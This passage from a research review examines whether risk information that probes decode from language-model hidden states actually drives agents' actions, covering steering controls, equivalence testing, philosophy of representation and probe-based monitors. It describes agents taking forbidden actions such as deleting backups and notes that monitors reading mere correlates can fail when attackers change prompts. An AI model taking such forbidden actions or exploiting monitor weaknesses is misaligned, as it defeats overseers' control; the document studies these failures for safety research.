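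Harding adds that it's less clear how much damage to expect where the system was already failing. This is a serious problem for safety experiments, which usually study failures. If an agent already takes a forbidden action, erasing the information that it's forbidden can't make the action worse, whether or not the agent uses that information. Counting actions after erasure therefore makes sense only when the agent behaved safely. For failures, a researcher can strengthen the signal that the action is forbidden and count how often the agent stops, or erase the signal and check whether the log odds of the action rise further.

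An edit that flips a probe's output may still leave most of the relevant information in place. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits hidden states into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each state from a small number of active components. It ranks the features by how closely they align with a probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly they affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Changing features that ranked highly on both lists altered the probe's output and the model's behaviour, while changing those that ranked highly only for the probe altered just the probe's output. A push along the whole probe direction changes both kinds of feature at once, so a weak effect on behaviour doesn't show that the model uses none of the information.

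One remedy is to compare the edit's effect with that of a real change in the input. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot models, scores steering by how well it reproduces the effect of such a change. If changing the policy in the prompt from "forbidden" to "permitted" raises an agent's deletion rate by 30 points, but the edit raises it by only 1, the edit has missed most of what the agent responds to. If neither the edit nor the real change has an effect, the evidence that the agent doesn't use the information is much stronger, as in Jin and colleagues' test of OpenVLA's instructions.

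The edit must also have the right sign on each trial. Adding the same vector on every trial may move some answers toward the truth and others away from it, leaving an average effect near zero. Jayabahu therefore used the true bit to choose the vector's sign. Neither sign had any effect on trials where the bit was 0, so the result ruled out cancellation only for those trials.

### Other routes and positive controls

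Information can reach the action from other layers, from earlier tokens or through text that the model writes. Li and colleagues patched only one layer in their failed repair of GPT-OSS-20B, and they note that patching several might have worked. Later layers may also undo an edit. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, cites evidence of circuits in language models that counteract interventions. To account for these possibilities, researchers can repeat the edit at every layer and position where the variable is decodable, then check that new probes no longer find the old value just before the action.

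If none of these interventions changes the action, a positive control has to show that they could have changed it. Han and colleagues ran such a check before interpreting their steering experiment. The check changed none of 400 answers, so instead of reporting a null result, they drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the information their probes read.

An edit can fail in two ways, so two positive controls would be better than one. First, the site may have no influence on the action. To rule this out, a researcher can edit a variable that does drive the action, such as the urgency of the request, at the same layer and position and by a similar amount. Second, the edit may not change the risk information in a form that later layers use. To rule this out, the researcher can apply the risk edit and ask the model whether the action is risky. If its answer changes but its action doesn't,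 the model uses the edited information for the answer and perhaps not for the action. This second control doesn't work with an edit chosen for its effect on the answer, such as Chen and colleagues' judgment direction.

The control on urgency also helps to meet the last condition, explaining what drives the action. Once researchers know the driver, they can weaken it until the model is almost equally likely to choose either option, then check whether risk changes which one it chooses. If it does, the model was using the risk all along, but the driver had a stronger effect. Sandmann and colleagues' chess network may be an example, since it found most of the winning moves once the researchers weakened its response to threats.

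### How small an effect counts as none

A statistically insignificant effect isn't evidence of no effect, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains the alternative, equivalence testing. Before seeing the data, researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter. They then test whether the data rule out effects that large in either direction.

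Suppose researchers edit the risk information in an agent's hidden states and measure the change in its rate of unsafe actions. They treat 5 percentage points as the smallest change that matters. If the interval for the change runs from −7 to +9 points, the result is inconclusive because the interval includes both zero and changes larger than 5 points in either direction. An interval from −2 to +3 points rules out changes of 5 points or more. If the other conditions hold, it supports *practical non-use*, meaning that the agent may use the information slightly, but not enough to matter.

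| Interval for the change in the unsafe-action rate | Conclusion, if 5 points is the smallest change that matters |
|---|---|
| −7 to +9 | Inconclusive |
| −2 to +3 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| +1 to +3 | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
| +2 to +9 | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |
| +6 to +12 | There is an effect large enough to matter |

The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one against an effect of +5 or more and one against an effect of −5 or less. If each test has a 5% error rate, passing both means the 90% interval is entirely between −5 and +5. Papers normally report 95% intervals, which are wider, so using them makes the test stricter.

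Narrow intervals take a lot of data. If about 40% of actions are unsafe, 200 independent runs with the edit and 200 without it give a 90% interval about 16 points wide, such as −7 to +9. An interval as narrow as −2 to +3 would take about 2,100 runs in each group. Running each scenario both with and without the edit takes far fewer runs when the edit rarely changes the action. If it flips the action in 4% of scenarios, about 175 pairs are enough for that width. The scenarios must be independent, so 20 rewordings of one scenario don't count as 20 scenarios.

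Pairing also shows how many actions changed in each direction. If an edit makes the model's action safer in 10% of scenarios and less safe in another 10%, the overall rate stays the same even though the model responds to the edit. Researchers should therefore report bounds on both the share of actions that flip and the overall rate.

A margin of 5 points would be far too wide for some actions, such as deleting a company's backups. If an edit flips the action in none of 3,000 independent scenarios, the data rule out a flip rate above about 0.1% with 95% confidence. With 100 scenarios, the same result rules out only rates above about 3%.

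The margin loses much of its value if researchers choose it after seeing the results, because they can pick one that the data satisfy. For *PRISM*, a reviewer suggested a margin of ±7 points for the difference between two versions of an intervention after the experimenters had seen the main results. All five comparisons passed, even with 98% intervals to account for the five tests. The paper still labels the analysis exploratory because nobody had shown independently that 7 points was negligible.

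Researchers who can't justify a margin can report the smallest one that their data would satisfy. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, does this for AUROC. Its bound is

estimate − 0.5 + 1.645 × standard error

for a 5% error rate and an estimate above 0.5. An AUROC of 0.508 with a standard error of 0.004 would give a bound of about 0.015. That AUROC differs significantly from chance, but the data rule out an advantage of more than 1.5 points. The study had over 11,000 paired trials, enough for a trivial effect to look significant, so a test against exactly 0.5 would have answered the wrong question.

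Readers must still decide whether an effect small enough to fall within such a bound would matter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls its bounds "exclusion bounds" for this reason and doesn't present them as proof of equivalence. It treats a replication with a wide bound as inconclusive, even though that replication also found no effect. Most null results from steering and patching would be more useful with such a bound.

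### Whether unused information is a representation

Many philosophers would object to the phrase "represented but not used" because they consider use part of what representation means. Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition, but information that the system does not use would not normally count as represented.

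The philosopher Nicholas Shea similarly holds that many explanations that appeal to representations depend on internal states that correlate with or correspond to things in the world, and that interact in processes that serve some task. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes the ways a medium can vary from the variations that a system's operations respond to. A hidden state can vary along thousands of dimensions, and some of those variations may not affect any later computation.

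Representations are supposed to explain behaviour, so a model should have to use information for it to count as represented. A hidden state correlates with many facts about the prompt, including many that don't affect what the model does. If every decodable fact counted as a representation, saying that a model represents something would explain very little. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe the opposite assumption, which underlies some probing research. In its strong form, the assumption is that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it.

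A probe could recover the state of the board from the activations of Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers the possibility that the network didn't use the information the probe had found. The paper cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor's condition that genuine representations must have causal powers. Othello-GPT met this condition, because editing the board state in its activations changed the moves it predicted.

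Harding's criterion of misrepresentation helps diagnose why a model fails. If a model acts wrongly because it misrepresents a risk, correcting the information in its hidden state should improve the action. If a probe already decodes the risk correctly, the hidden state may need no correction, and the fault probably lies in how the later layers use the information. This inference assumes that the later layers decode the state in roughly the same way as the probe.

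*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria depend on the task, which makes claims about representation less general. The same model could represent a rule when it judges an action but not when it chooses one. That may be a drawback for a general theory of what models represent, but it looks more like an advantage for studying agents, because safety researchers need to describe models that use a rule to judge actions but not to choose them.

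A belief has to meet more standards than use alone. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to some degree. The representation should be accurate where the model ought to have true beliefs, coherent across related sentences, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to determine its output. In earlier work, they showed that the accuracy of truth probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences.

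Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use by imagining that they ask a model what to take on a walk in the rain, then push its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model switches from recommending an umbrella to recommending a newspaper, that is evidence that it used the belief. By this standard, a decodable risk signal that doesn't guide action is not a belief that the action is risky. Knowledge ordinarily requires belief, so titles such as *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* claim more than a probe can show.

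### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued for years over whether being able to decode something from brain activity shows that the brain represents it. Brain scans add a difficulty that language models don't have, because functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which other brain areas don't use as a signal. A classifier may therefore succeed on patterns that play no part in the brain's processing. A probe on a language model at least receives the same numbers as the model's next layer.

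Experiments on monkeys come closest to testing for unused information. When monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, the activity of neurons in a parietal area called LIP predicts their choice. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues silenced LIP with a drug and found no measurable effect on the monkeys' judgments. Silencing MT, an area that responds to motion, made the judgments much worse. The experiment therefore had a decodable signal, a null result and a positive control, although the control was in a different area.

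That conclusion left the question open. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two timescales*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) found that silencing LIP on one side of the brain did bias the monkeys' choices, but the bias faded while the area remained silent, which suggests that other areas compensated. A language model with frozen weights can't relearn a task during an experiment, but it can have redundant copies of information, so experiments on it also need to cover the other routes that information could take.

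### Naming the two findings separately

Researchers can avoid much of the disagreement about the word "representation" by stating what they found. For example, they can report that a probe decodes the risk at the moment of choice and that replacing that information changes at most 2% of actions, whether or not they count unused information as a representation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) supports separating these findings by matching each of Harding's criteria to a type of experiment. A successful probe is evidence of information, worse performance after removing the information is evidence of use, and better performance after correcting it is evidence of misrepresentation.

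The same paper describes probing as giving an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use. That holds only if the probe can extract everything that the later layers can. Rozanova and colleagues' experiment with erased answers suggests that a linear probe can't, so its score may be too low as well as too high.

The terms still affect how people understand a result. "The model represents the risk but ignores it" suggests that the model has recognised the danger and fails only to act on it. Decoding a correlate of danger from the hidden states isn't enough to justify that conclusion.

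### What a monitor needs and what a repair needs

A monitor only has to predict reliably. If a probe detects that an action is forbidden and the agent calls the tool anyway, software outside the model can block the call. This works whether or not the model's own layers use the information the probe reads.

Whether the model uses the information affects how long a monitor is likely to keep working. A probe that reads a cause of the action should keep predicting it as long as that cause remains important. If the probe reads only a correlate, it needs frequent testing on new data, because it may fail as soon as users or attackers change the kind of prompt they send. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) found an extreme failure in a controlled artificial task, where a detector's output became inverted on data unlike its training data.

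A repair depends on what drives the action, and the best remedy differs between the five situations:

| Situation | Repair most likely to help |
|---|---|
| Absent | Give the model the information, or train it to look for it |
| Present and unused | Train the model to act on the information |
| Used but outweighed | Give the risk more weight, or reduce the pull of the task |
| Used for another output | Train on the actions themselves, not only on stated judgments |
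| Used only once written out | Have the model write a verdict before it acts |

Choosing the wrong remedy can waste a lot of effort. Training a model to recognise risks more accurately won't help much if it already recognises them but an urgent request outweighs them. Having the model write a verdict before it acts is easy, but the verdict has to be right, and the model may still go ahead if the verdict has little effect on its action.

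The direction a probe finds may be a reasonable place to start when repairing a model. Belinkov cites a 2021 study in which a model's predictions tended to follow the properties that were easier to extract from it. But another study in the same review found that features with high probe scores often did not matter when the model learned a task.

Several attempts to correct a model's behaviour using information detected in its hidden states have failed. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* found that probes could identify medical errors that steering with a fixed vector didn't correct. It also cites a study of clinical triage in which hidden states could be used to identify hazards with an AUROC of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention failed to make use of that information. In *Located but Not Releasable*, stronger steering at a site with a verified influence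 on behaviour had larger effects, but none was large enough to produce the desired behaviour. A targeted repair therefore requires both knowing what drives an action and having an intervention strong enough to change it.
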